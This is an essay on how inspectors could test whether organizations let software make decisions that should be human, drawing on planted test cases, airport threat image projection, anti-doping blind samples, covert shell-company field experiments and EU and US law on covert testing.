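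The tester could also try to get the organization to visit a page the tester controls, for example by including a link to an applicant's portfolio. The page could record how the visitor scrolls and moves the mouse. But security software often opens links in incoming email before anyone reads it, which would look like automation even in an organization where people make every decision. Many banks and ministries would not open the link at all. If somebody did, the recording would show that a person had looked at the portfolio, but not that the same person made the decision.

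Alternatively, the organization could let inspectors record how its staff work on real files. This would give inspectors the same kind of data that a survey company has, but it is a much bigger concession than accepting a few test applications. Staff who knew about the recording might also read more carefully than usual.

Recording the screen would also not show whether the person at the keyboard was exercising any judgment. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34.3% of Prolific respondents reported using AI to answer open-ended questions. Many of them could pass a check for browsing agents, because a person was operating the browser. A loan officer who opens each file, scrolls to the end and types in the software's recommended decision would look just as human.

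## Planted cases that test whether a human reviewer is deciding

An inspector can test whether that loan officer is exercising any judgment by slipping in a file that the software appears to have got wrong. The file might show a recommendation to approve a loan for an applicant who earns $3,000 a month and already owes $9,000 a month in repayments. An officer who reads the file will stop, while one who just types in the recommendation will approve the loan. This is a planted case, an artificial case with a known right answer that a tester inserts into a reviewer's real workload. Airports and anti-doping authorities have long used planted cases, mainly to check whether people do their jobs well.

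### How often people follow a recommendation

Planted cases are only worth the trouble if people sign recommendations without much thought. Wilson, Sim and colleagues studied this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) with 528 people recruited online. For each of four vacancies, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had checked beforehand that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified.

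Participants decided on the first vacancy alone. For the other three they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI, though the researchers had set them in advance. The results for highly paid jobs were:

| Recommendations | Share that favored white candidates | Participants who chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased toward white candidates | 74% | 75% |
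| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Always for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Always against them | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced a moderate bias almost exactly, and the pattern was similar for low-paid jobs. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them.

This is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than it looks. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so a careful person could reasonably have used the recommendation to break a tie. The AI also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have approved an obvious mistake. Participants chose that candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials (15%), compared with an expected 60% if they had picked at random. Most of them were probably reading the résumés, although the recommendations also steered them away from the unqualified candidate in three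 of four rounds.

Other researchers have given people wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with one from the general public. The rate of following wrong advice was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. This suggests that reviewers may also let more errors through in offices where overruling the software means filling in a form.

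People may also be more careful in their own jobs than in an online experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of over-reliance on AI in nine studies and no evidence of it in four others. All four gave experts tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine did the same and found much weaker effects. An inspector can therefore infer little about a particular bank or ministry from rates of over-reliance measured in a laboratory, and would have to measure how its own staff behave.

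### Fictional weapons in airport luggage

Airports already measure this kind of attention with threat image projection, which adds fake weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce it at airport checkpoints.

The software picks an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb from a library and merges it into the image of a real bag at a random position. If the screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately reveals whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again with the threat removed from the image; otherwise, staff search the bag. The software records each fictional threat as a hit or a miss, and the proportion of hits is the screener's score. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score too low, and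 some airports also reward or penalize staff based on their scores.

The fictional threats are meant to improve attention as well as measure it. Real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people missed more targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects in each image and decided sooner that nothing was there. An officer who checks the work of good software is in the same position, because the software is seldom wrong.

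In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million fictional threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The system added one to 2.9% of bags. The researchers first asked how many fictional threats it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. They calculated the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of the variation that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. About 100 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression. A reliability of 0.9, preferable when a score affects someone's job, took between 357 and 728, but the average screener saw only 345 in six months.

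They also checked the scores against covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to get real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of 1,184 tests. If a screener's score on fictional threats was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding the real item were nearly 50% higher. For an average screener, that would mean finding about 85% of items instead of 79%. An earlier study had found a correlation between the two measures in one data set but not in another. The new study is much larger, so the scores probably are related to how well screeners find real weapons.

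The main criticism is that screeners can learn to recognize the fictional images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 34% looked wrong. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. Of the images showing loose items in a tray, 65% looked wrong, compared with 8% of those showing bags.

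A screener who learns to spot these flaws could get a good score without being good at finding weapons. But screeners at that airport detected 88% of the fictional threats, so even if they caught all of the 34% that looked wrong, they must also have caught (88 − 34) / 66, or about 82%, of the realistic ones.

Reviewers can also recognize a planted image because they have seen it before. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, each library held about 1,000 images, showing only about 250 objects from four angles each, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year. Average scores rose during the study. The data don't show whether the screeners got better at their jobs or got to know the images. The rise also made the test less informative, because it can't separate people who nearly all get high scores. By the last six months, it took 189 fictional threats to reach the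 reliability that 93 had given at the start.

The airport's score counts only hits and misses, so a screener who reported a threat in every bag would score 100%. Similarly, if every file planted in a test of loan officers had a wrong recommendation, an officer who always overruled the software would get a perfect score. An inspector should therefore also plant files in which the software's recommendation is right.

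### Doping samples that laboratories can't recognize

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) tests whole laboratories in a similar way. It sends each accredited laboratory at least 15 "blind" samples a year. The laboratory knows these are tests but doesn't know what the samples contain. Because it could take special care over them, it also receives at least five "double-blind" samples, which look like ordinary samples from athletes.

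WADA's *ISL* (2021), its standard for laboratories, describes how to make test samples pass for real ones. The urine should preferably come from volunteers who took the banned substance in a controlled study, because the body breaks a drug down into a characteristic pattern of chemicals. If such a study isn't possible, the people preparing the sample add the expected chemicals to the urine instead. A parcel from WADA's usual supplier would give the test away, so WADA relies on anti-doping organizations that collect real samples to include the test samples among their own.

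Everyone involved has agreed to take part. The volunteers give informed consent and can't be athletes who might face doping tests. The anti-doping organizations know about the planted samples and cooperate. The laboratories accept planted samples as a condition of accreditation, but they don't know which samples are planted or when they will arrive.

A laboratory can lose its accreditation for making mistakes. It gets 10 penalty points for missing a banned substance and 15 or 20, depending on the type of error, for reporting one that isn't there. If it collects 20 points from double-blind samples within a year, WADA's experts recommend suspending it or barring it from the analysis concerned. However, a laboratory that finds and reports its own miss and promptly fixes the cause can have all 10 points removed. The version of WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* due to take effect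 in January 2027 keeps the double-blind samples. Its possible grounds for suspension include three unrelated misses in a year's test samples, or two unrelated false positives.

Five samples a year can reveal only serious failings. A laboratory that missed 10% of banned substances would get all five right 59% of the time, and more often if some contained nothing banned. The scoring of measurements may also be too lenient. Meija and Barroso (2023), in *WADA External Quality Assessment Scheme (EQAS) and its new statistical framework*, counted no unsatisfactory results among 1,350 measurements in the first round of 2023 and took this as a sign that the evaluation was conservative.

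### Ten misses out of ten

Suppose an inspector plants ten files with wrong recommendations, and an officer approves all ten. If an attentive officer would catch each error at least half the time, and the errors are independent, the probability of missing all ten is at most

(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024 ≈ 0.1%

The number of misses needed for evidence this strong depends on how easy the errors are to spot:

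| Errors an attentive officer would catch | Misses in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 20 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 79%, as in the airport's covert tests | 5 |
| 90% | 3 |

The inspector should measure the figure in the first column, rather than guess it, by giving the same files, without recommendations, to officers known to read carefully. The ten errors should also be of different kinds. An officer who never learned to check repayments against income might read every page and still miss ten errors of that sort, and those ten misses would provide little more evidence than one.

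Testing many officers increases the risk of a false accusation. Among 100 attentive officers who each catch half the errors, the probability that at least one misses all ten is about 9%. Using 11 errors and requiring an officer to miss all of them would reduce this to below 5%.

A run of misses is also a poor way to detect partial rubber-stamping. An officer who reads half the files and catches half the errors in them would have a 75% chance of missing any one planted error, but only about a 6% chance of missing all ten. A better test would use more files and compare the proportion of errors the officer catches with the attentive officers' rate. Some of the errors should also go into the pile that gets the least attention, like the red candidates in the ICO's example.

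Even if the officer missed all ten errors, that would show only that the officer was not paying attention to them. Airport screeners miss fictional weapons even when no software has told them the bag is safe, so an officer might miss errors because of tiredness, poor training or a quota of 60 files a day.

To find out whether the software is responsible, the inspector can randomly give some officers the bad file marked "approve" and others the same file with no recommendation. If 20% approve it without a recommendation and 95% approve it with one, the software is effectively deciding most of these cases. If 95% approve it either way, the officers are careless, but the recommendation makes no difference. By the formula used for job applications, a couple of dozen files should be enough to detect a 75-point gap.

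Catching the errors doesn't prove that a person is deciding either. The bank could run a second program that warns the officer about inconsistent files. An officer might also stop obvious mistakes but leave every borderline case to the software. Similarly, participants in the résumé experiment mostly avoided the unqualified candidate but followed the AI when choosing among the others. The inspector should also plant borderline files, randomize their recommendations, and see how often the decision changes with the recommendation.

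### Why the tester needs access

An outsider can send a bank an absurd loan application but can't control what the software recommends. If the bank rejects the application, the software may have recommended rejection and the officer may have accepted the recommendation without reading the application. The outsider can learn whether the officer is deciding only if the software makes a mistake that an attentive person would obviously catch, and good software will rarely make one.

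The tester instead has to change the recommendation before the officer sees it. This requires the organization's cooperation or an inspector inside it with the right to insert files. Someone also has to stop the decision from taking effect, as the airport's system does when it shows the bag again without the fictional weapon. A bank would have to block the payment on a planted loan. The applicants should be fictitious, because a wrong recommendation on a real person's file could lead the officer to deny that person a loan.

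Managers who cooperate with the test might warn their staff. WADA reduces this risk by keeping the contents of its samples secret and having other organizations deliver them. An inspector could similarly write the files, choose when they arrive and keep the list of right answers, so that the bank's managers know only that planted cases exist.

Officers would probably know that too. If an inspector planted many errors in a single month, officers might read carefully that month and then stop. A permanent program that planted errors at a low rate would avoid this, and might keep officers more attentive in general. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, an officer who decides 20 files a day would see about 12 planted cases a month.

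## Requests for anonymous companies sent to firms in 182 countries

Planted cases need the cooperation of the organization being tested, which an inspector may not get from a foreign government. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested compliance with an international rule without that cooperation. They posed as customers who wanted an anonymous company and recorded whether the firms that set up companies asked for proof of identity. A delegation limit in a treaty would work like this rule, because states would sign it but banks, employers and other organizations would have to apply it.

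### The rule and the invented customers

A shell company has no real business but can own property and hold bank accounts. Most are legal, but one whose owner nobody can trace is very useful to criminals. In 2009, a search of a plane in Bangkok turned up North Korean weapons bound for Iran. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, and there was no information on who controlled the company.

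The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires governments to be able to find a company's real owner. More than 180 countries have committed to its standards. Few governments collect owners' identity documents themselves, so in practice the rule depends on company formation agents, which register companies for a fee and are supposed to collect the documents.

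In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman report the results of sending 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these agents in 182 countries. The emails came from 21 invented consultants who wanted to limit their legal liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. The FATF standard permits all three aims, but an agent breaks it by failing to ask for identity documents.

The researchers randomized which agents received which email. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a low-risk country such as Norway or New Zealand. Other consultants came from countries with high corruption and said they worked in government procurement. Still others had a profile that suggested terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international standard or the penalties for breaking it, and some offered to pay extra if the agent ignored the standard.

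The team used interviews with agents and visits to trade conferences to make the emails plausible. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, describe 33 different wordings, so that agents who compared notes would not find identical messages, and proxy servers that hid the emails' American origin. They graded each reply by the documents it asked for:

- compliant, if the agent wanted photo identification with a notary's or similar certification
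- partially compliant, if the agent wanted photo identification without certification
- non-compliant, if the agent wanted no photo identification
- refusal, if the agent turned the customer down

The researchers ended the exchange at that point, so they measured what agents said they would require and not what they would have done at sale. This seems to be a minor problem, because in an earlier study Sharman had pursued 45 agents to the final step and none changed their requirements.

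### Tax havens did better than rich countries

Across the project, 48% of replies included no request for proper identification, and 22% included no request for any identification. Although the customer's profile suggested terrorist financing, one agent offered to form a company anonymously for an extra $25 and added that "we don't require any documents from you at all."

The team's papers use different subsets of the emails, so their figures don't match exactly. Allred and colleagues analyzed 1,639 agents in 176 countries and compared tax havens, developing countries and members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries:

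| | OECD | Tax havens | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 46.6% | 33.5% | 55.5% |
| Asked for certified photo identification, share of all requests | 13.3% | 36.5% | 9.6% |
| Asked for less than that, share of all requests | 27.4% | 23.6% | 24.7% |
| Asked for less than that, share of replies | 51.2% | 35.5% | 55.6% |
| Asked for no photo identification, share of all requests | 13.1% | 4.8% | 7.9% |

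Agents in tax havens asked for proper identification nearly three times as often as agents in the rich countries that wrote the rule. Allred and colleagues suggest that small havens follow the rule because they depend on the incorporation business, and being blacklisted by the FATF would hurt it. Agents elsewhere may also have been unaware of the rule. In a later survey, about 70% of agents didn't know the global standards, and awareness was higher in the havens.

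Agents in OECD countries were more likely than those in developing countries to ask for no photo identification, but they also asked for certified identification more often, so which group did worse depends on the measure.

The researchers also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of agents a criminal would have to approach before one offered an untraceable company. Allred and colleagues put the worldwide figure at about four, because 25.5% of requests led to an offer that fell short of the standard. However, most of those agents asked for an uncertified copy of a passport or similar document. If only the 8.9% that wanted no photo identification are counted, the criminal would need about 11 attempts. IFC Review's *Global Shell Games* points out that countries can score well for different reasons. Agents in the Cayman Islands usually asked for documents, while American law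 firms mostly refused or did not reply.

### Ratings of countries hardly predicted what firms did

Before these experiments, governments judged compliance mainly through the FATF's evaluations, which used questionnaires, visits and discussions among member states to rate each country on each rule. According to Allred and colleagues, these ratings largely reflected the laws a country had adopted. Ratings on two of the three relevant rules, both about checking customers' identity, did not significantly predict how a country's agents behaved. Ratings on the third, about tracing a company's real owner, were a significant predictor but explained less than 4% of the variation.

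Some of this mismatch must be noise, because the study reached only about nine agents per country on average, too few for even a perfect rating to predict the results well. But noise can't explain why tax havens as a group did so much better than OECD countries.

States could make the same mistake if they judged compliance with a delegation limit by the laws each had passed. A country that requires a human decision on every loan but never checks whether its banks obey might have more automated lending decisions than a country with a vaguer law and a strict regulator.

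### Mentioning terrorism, penalties or extra money

Customers with a possible link to terrorism received fewer replies and fewer offers of anonymous companies. Agents also asked them for identity documents less often, probably because some careful agents, who would have asked an ordinary customer for a passport, did not reply to them.

The effect of mentioning penalties varies between the papers. Among the 1,264 agents in *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013), those who read about penalties were significantly less likely to reply and less likely to comply. Among the 1,639 agents in the 2017 paper, mentioning penalties had no significant effect on compliance overall, but in tax havens it reduced the share of agents who asked for certified identification from 39.8% to 23.6%, a result that survived a Bonferroni correction. The share who did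 not reply there rose from 34.8% to 45.3%, so non-replies could account for up to two-thirds of the fall.

*Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2015) covers 1,793 agents. The team's summary, *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), reports that offering to pay extra reduced compliance and that mentioning international law had no significant effect. Agents replied less often to customers who posed a corruption risk and were less likely to ask them for proper identification.

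### What silence means

Allred and colleagues graded 2,280 requests (elsewhere the paper gives the total as 2,161), and 46.9% of them received no answer. An agent might have ignored the email because it seemed suspicious, which has the same effect as a refusal. The agent might also have been too busy, or a spam filter might have deleted the message.

The result depends heavily on why some agents didn't reply. If every silent agent was being careful, 25.5% of agents fell short of the standard. If every silent agent would have sold the company without proper identification, the figure is 72.4%. The often-quoted 48% is based on the assumption that silent agents are like those who replied. The comparison between countries also depends on how silence is interpreted. If every silent agent was being careful, tax havens did better than OECD countries by only 3.8 percentage points, which could be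 chance with fewer than 600 requests to each group. The gap in the share of agents who asked for no photo identification is too large to be chance, so I think the havens really did better.

The researchers wrote again to the agents who had not replied, asking only whether the firm was still in business and served international customers, without mentioning taxes or confidentiality. Fewer than 5% answered. Agents who had ignored the first request out of caution would have had little reason to ignore this one, so caution probably does not explain most of the non-responses. The check is not conclusive, because an agent who had marked the first email as spam might never have seen the second.

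The researchers chose at random which version of the email to send. Lost emails and busy agents should therefore be equally common for each version, so a difference in response rates must come from the text. In tax havens, 45% of agents did not answer emails that mentioned penalties, compared with 23% for emails that appealed to shared norms, so at least some agents did not reply because of what the email said.

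A tester looking for automated judgment can copy this design by randomly sending a ministry ordinary or unusual requests and comparing how often each kind goes unanswered. If 45% of the ordinary requests and 60% of the unusual ones got no reply, the unusual content would have raised the non-reply rate by about 15 percentage points. The tester still wouldn't know whether an official had read the requests, because spam filters also react to content, and few delegation limits would forbid them. The tester could reduce this problem by using the ministry's own web form or sending letters.

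Testers also have to send more requests when many go unanswered. A couple of dozen requests might be enough to detect a 50-point effect, but if the effect shows only in replies and 23% of requests get one, as when the team wrote to banks, the tester would have to send more than 100.

### Twelve real companies looking for a bank account

A shell company is most useful to a criminal once it has a bank account, so the team then tested banks, this time setting up real companies. According to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), the locations included Australia and New Zealand as low-risk countries, the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles as tax havens, and Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh as countries with high corruption. A trust formed in Pakistan signaled a risk of terrorist financing.

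Banks are supposed to take a "risk-based approach", which means checking risky customers more thoroughly. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), a paper for a Central Bank of The Bahamas conference, describes a test of this. The researchers emailed about 5,000 banks three times each, at least three months apart. They randomized which company was asking, whether the email mentioned rules, penalties or a wish for secrecy, and whether the company's business was worth $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. They also approached about 7,000 intermediary firms.

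Before the experiment, the researchers sent every bank a harmless question about international customers to help them interpret silence later. About 75% did not reply. The researchers then phoned a random sample of 95 silent banks, and more than three-quarters were unreachable. During the experiment, the banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 emails (22.7%), close to the response rate for the harmless question. Most silent banks therefore seem never to answer emails from strangers. Asking the harmless question first is better than asking it afterwards, because the test can't yet have made the banks suspicious.

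The banks that replied hardly distinguished between risky and safe customers. The request for secrecy and the link to Pakistan led to somewhat more refusals, but most other risks did not lead banks to check identity more carefully. The amount of money made no significant difference. The researchers had asked 116 scholars to predict the results, and the scholars expected many more and much larger effects.

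*A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2020), an earlier draft on the central bank's website, gives counts for the first round of about 5,000 emails. Only about one bank in a thousand asked for everything the team thought the standard required. The team then relaxed its definition of compliance to asking for a copy of the real owner's photo identification, which 173 banks did and 328 did not. In the 2021 version, about a third of the replies that asked for identification did not specify the owner's, so a hired stand-in could have supplied their own passport instead.

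The published article, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), likewise concludes that banks "only marginally differentiated", if at all, between high-risk and low-risk customers. The researchers favor the explanation that banks follow organizational scripts, which are habits and standard procedures that produce the same response whoever is asking. Many replies were clearly based on templates, which banks use so that employees don't decide each case in their own way.

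These banks show on a large scale how employees following a manual can look like software to someone testing for automation. A tester who got a standard reply to an odd request might conclude that nobody had read the request, when an employee had read it and followed the manual exactly.

### The ethics of deceiving firms abroad

The team had approval for both projects from university ethics committees, which review experiments on people. The bank study went through committees at the University of Texas at Austin in 2015, Brigham Young University in 2016 and Cambridge in 2017. The 2020 draft also says that the team notified the US Treasury's financial crime agency in March 2018, before the full study began. With that notice, the agency could have kept investigators from wasting time on reports about the researchers' own companies, though the draft doesn't say whether it replied.

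Allred and colleagues admit that deception is ethically contentious, but they defend its use in the first project with four conditions based on the Belmont Report, a 1978 American statement of research ethics: the burden is low, the benefits are high, nobody is harmed, and no other method would work. An agent spent five to ten minutes on each reply, often using standard text, so the 1,210 replies in their paper took roughly 100 to 200 hours of other people's time. They argue that a survey would have been useless because few firms would admit to breaking the rules.

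I find the defense of the burden on the firms convincing. It is harder to be sure that nobody was harmed. An employee who received an email from an apparent terrorist financier might have worried about it or reported it to the police, and the replies alone would not show that. The researchers protected the firms by removing their names from the data. A verifier enforcing a treaty couldn't do the same, because its purpose would be to find out who had broken the rule.

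The bank study involved less deception, partly because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. The research assistants used their real names, the companies existed, and the revenue figures came from projects the researchers had worked on. The team also dropped a plan to offer banks extra money for skipping the identity check, because some countries forbid such offers. However, they did not tell the banks that the emails were research, and they routed messages through other countries so they appeared to come from where the companies were registered. Their description of the study as free of "active deception" is therefore slightly too favorable.

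In *Banking bad?*, Findley and colleagues add that ethics reviews should give more weight to the public good and to "studying up", meaning research that holds powerful organizations to account. The usual rules exist mainly to protect vulnerable people, which a global bank is not. The argument is weaker for company formation agents, some of which are just one person.

An ethics committee in Texas or Cambridge can decide whether its researchers behave acceptably, but it has no authority to consent on behalf of a bank in Bangladesh or the Bangladeshi government.

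### Letters to addresses that do not exist

A simpler experiment tested governments. For *Letter Grading Government Efficiency* (2014), the economists Chong, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer mailed ten letters to non-existent business addresses in each of 159 countries. International postal rules require the post office to return such letters to the sender. About 60% came back to the United States, taking more than six months on average.

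The experiment did not trick anyone into a long correspondence and cost each postal service almost nothing. However, ten letters per country are too few to rank countries with similar return rates. If six out of ten came back, the country's true return rate could be from about 26% to 88%.

A missing letter is easier to interpret than an unanswered email because the postal service has a duty to return the letter, although it may have been lost in the United States. A company formation agent who ignores an email breaks no rule. An agreement with a delegation limit could make an unanswered application similarly informative by requiring organizations to answer every application within, say, 60 days. A ministry could then no longer avoid a test by ignoring it, but it could still send every applicant a form letter.

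Both teams acted as private researchers, not for a state, and neither asked the countries concerned for consent. A government that sent the same emails would have to consider international law as well as the criminal and survey laws of the country it was testing. International law generally forbids a state's officials to investigate on another state's territory without permission. Whether sending an email from abroad counts is debatable, but the receiving country's government might well say that it does.

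A country that discovered a foreign agency writing to its banks under false names would probably suspect espionage and might retaliate by testing the other country's banks in the same way. It would also have reason to doubt the results, because a rival government could choose which organizations to test and which results to publish. Findley and colleagues, by contrast, had registered their research plan in advance and had no power to impose sanctions.

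## Laws that authorize or forbid covert testing

A government can pass a law allowing it to test organizations in its own country. A European Union law lets inspectors hide who they are, and it has applied to AI systems since August 2026. United States federal law protects some covert testers and requires states to use others, but a tester could also go to prison under it.

### False names in EU product inspections

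Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check whether goods such as toys and phone chargers meet EU rules. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) requires every member state to give these authorities a minimum set of powers. Under Article 14(4)(j), they can acquire product samples, "including under a cover identity", and inspect or reverse-engineer them to find breaches and obtain evidence. An inspector can order a charger from a web shop under an invented name, so the seller can't specially choose one for the inspection.

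The regulation also requires authorities to act in proportion to the harm, and it lets member states make them get a court's approval first. Authorities can use information in any format as evidence but must respect commercial secrets. Before ordering a company to do something, they must normally give it at least 10 working days to respond, and the order must state its exact grounds.

Inspectors usually take samples unannounced, according to NMSO's *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025), a guide by experts from the national authorities. Inspectors should label and store each sample to prevent tampering, and keep a record signed by the inspector and a representative of the company. An undercover buyer can't ask for the seller's signature, so they would need other proof of where the sample came from.

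Authorities have needed help with the power to use mystery shopping, even for ordinary goods. One aim of CASP2022, a joint EU project, was to improve their understanding of mystery shopping under the regulation.

### How the power came to cover AI

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends these powers to AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 74* page says that every reference to a product in the 2019 regulation includes the AI systems the Act covers, and every reference to an economic operator includes the Act's operators. These include deployers, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74* defines as people or bodies using an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal purposes. A bank that scores loan applicants with software is therefore covered, even if it bought the software.

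Article 74(5) adds that authorities may use the cover-identity power "remotely, as appropriate". Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, found no explanation of this phrase in the Act, but they suggest that an authority might not have to be in the same country as the organization it investigates. When they wrote, no court had referred a question about the 2019 regulation to the EU's Court of Justice, so that court had not ruled on the cover-identity power.

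A country's financial regulator normally supervises how banks use AI in their financial services, and a data protection authority or similar body supervises how the police use it. The European Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. According to the Commission's *Article 75* page, the AI Office supervises an organization that uses such a system only if that organization, or another company in the same group, also provides it. A ministry that screens applications with a company's chatbot would therefore come under a national authority.

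The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the AI Office its powers over these systems. It added Article 75a to the AI Act, which gives the AI Office all the powers in Article 14(4), including the power to use a cover identity. The AI Office can use these powers even before it opens an investigation, which matters for covert tests because it must notify the organization once an investigation opens.

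The AI Office must also tell a provider the subject and purpose of any inspection, including a remote one. Recital 33, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, bars the AI Office from using a related power to get around such conditions, but allows it to use powers for which the regulation sets none. Article 75a has detailed rules for inspections but none for cover identities, so the AI Office can probably buy a sample secretly. But if it sent a company invented applications to see how its software responded, the company could argue that this was really a remote inspection and required notice.

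### Whether a test application is a sample

An inspector who subscribes to a résumé-screening tool under a false name can run invented résumés through it, much as the journalists did with the interview software. This is similar to buying a charger to test it. An inspector who instead applies for a job at a company that uses the tool gets only a rejection letter and has nothing to reverse-engineer.

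The best argument for counting the application as a sample is that the AI Act extends the power to deployers. Most deployers don't sell AI systems, so a power limited to purchases would be of little use against them. The option to act remotely also makes more sense for software that stays on an organization's own servers.

On the other hand, the regulation refers to acquiring a product, and the applicant never acquires the software. The authorities' guide is about physical goods that inspectors can seal and store. A court may also hesitate to interpret a power to deceive people broadly when authorities have other ways to get evidence. They can demand documents and carry out unannounced inspections, and for high-risk systems, the Act gives them access to the provider's training data. They can also ask for the source code if tests and audits based on the provider's information prove insufficient.

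The outcome is hard to predict. A conversation with a company's public chatbot would be an easier case than a loan application, because the customer uses the AI system directly.

The power may also not cover a test for hidden automation. It applies to AI systems, and the authority may be testing a bank because the bank denies using one. If loan officers do decide every case, there is no AI system to sample, and the authority has deceived people to whom the AI Act does not apply. The authority could reduce this risk by first collecting passive evidence of automation. A legislature could remove the problem by explicitly allowing inspectors to apply under a false name to any organization subject to a delegation limit.

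### What an EU authority could test today

An authority also needs a rule to enforce, and the AI Act doesn't reserve loan or hiring decisions for people. The closest it comes is a requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems, which the 2026 amendments postponed. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the affected uses. The amended dates, from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, are:

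| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Most bans on particular uses of AI | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties to tell people about AI | August 2, 2026 |
| New bans on AI-generated sexual images without consent and child abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk systems in hiring, credit and similar areas | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the high-risk rules exempt a system already on the market before they apply, unless its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an old scoring system for years without having to comply. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.

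The disclosure duties are more useful for now. The law firm COBALT points out that they have applied since August 2, 2026, despite the delay to the high-risk rules. An inspector could write to a bank's chatbot as an ordinary customer and see whether it discloses that it is AI, though the answer would not show whether a person or software decides on loans.

Article 22 of the GDPR is closer to a delegation limit and already applies. However, data protection authorities enforce it with the powers listed in the GDPR, and that list doesn't mention cover identities. The AI Office could not collect the evidence for them, because Article 75a allows it to use the information only for the purposes of the AI Act.

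No authority seems to have published a case in which it used a cover identity to test an AI system. Some countries may not be ready to run such tests. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page listed a national contact for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those appointments were not final. However, the *Market surveillance* page of the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, lists checks on samples of AI products among an authority's tasks. The most advanced general-purpose models come under separate rules, and for these the AI Office prefers to start with discussions, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice".

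The Commission is also evaluating the 2019 regulation before revising it, according to the survey form in EPF's *MSR Evaluation and Impact Assessment* (2026). The revision would be a good time to settle whether a test application counts as a sample.

### Testers who sue American landlords

In the United States, a private tester can sometimes sue an organization. To sue in federal court, a person needs "standing", which requires a concrete injury. A tester who applies for an apartment without wanting it doesn't seem to lose much if refused.

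In Havens Realty v. Coleman (1982), the Supreme Court considered whether housing testers can sue for discrimination. A nonprofit in Richmond, Virginia, had sent Black and white testers to ask about apartments. According to the complaint, the company told Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, four times that it had no apartments available, while telling white testers that it did. The Fair Housing Act forbids falsely telling "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable. The Court held that the lie itself injured Coleman, even if she did not want to rent. A white tester could not sue on the same ground because the company had told that tester the truth.

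The Court also allowed the nonprofit to sue, because the company's conduct had allegedly disrupted its housing counseling. But in FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine (2024), the Court ruled that an organization can't create standing just by spending money to gather information about a defendant and campaign against it. An organization that sent test requests to banks would therefore need some injury other than the cost of the tests in order to sue.

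Acheson Hotels v. Laufer (2023) left open how far Havens extends. Deborah Laufer, who has a disability, had sued more than 600 hotels, alleging that their websites lacked information about accessible rooms. She did not plan to stay at the hotels, and appeals courts disagreed about whether she had standing. The Supreme Court took the case but did not decide the question, because Laufer dropped her claim after a court disciplined one of the lawyers involved. Justice Thomas would have ruled against Laufer, reasoning that disability law bans discrimination but does not give everyone a right to the information.

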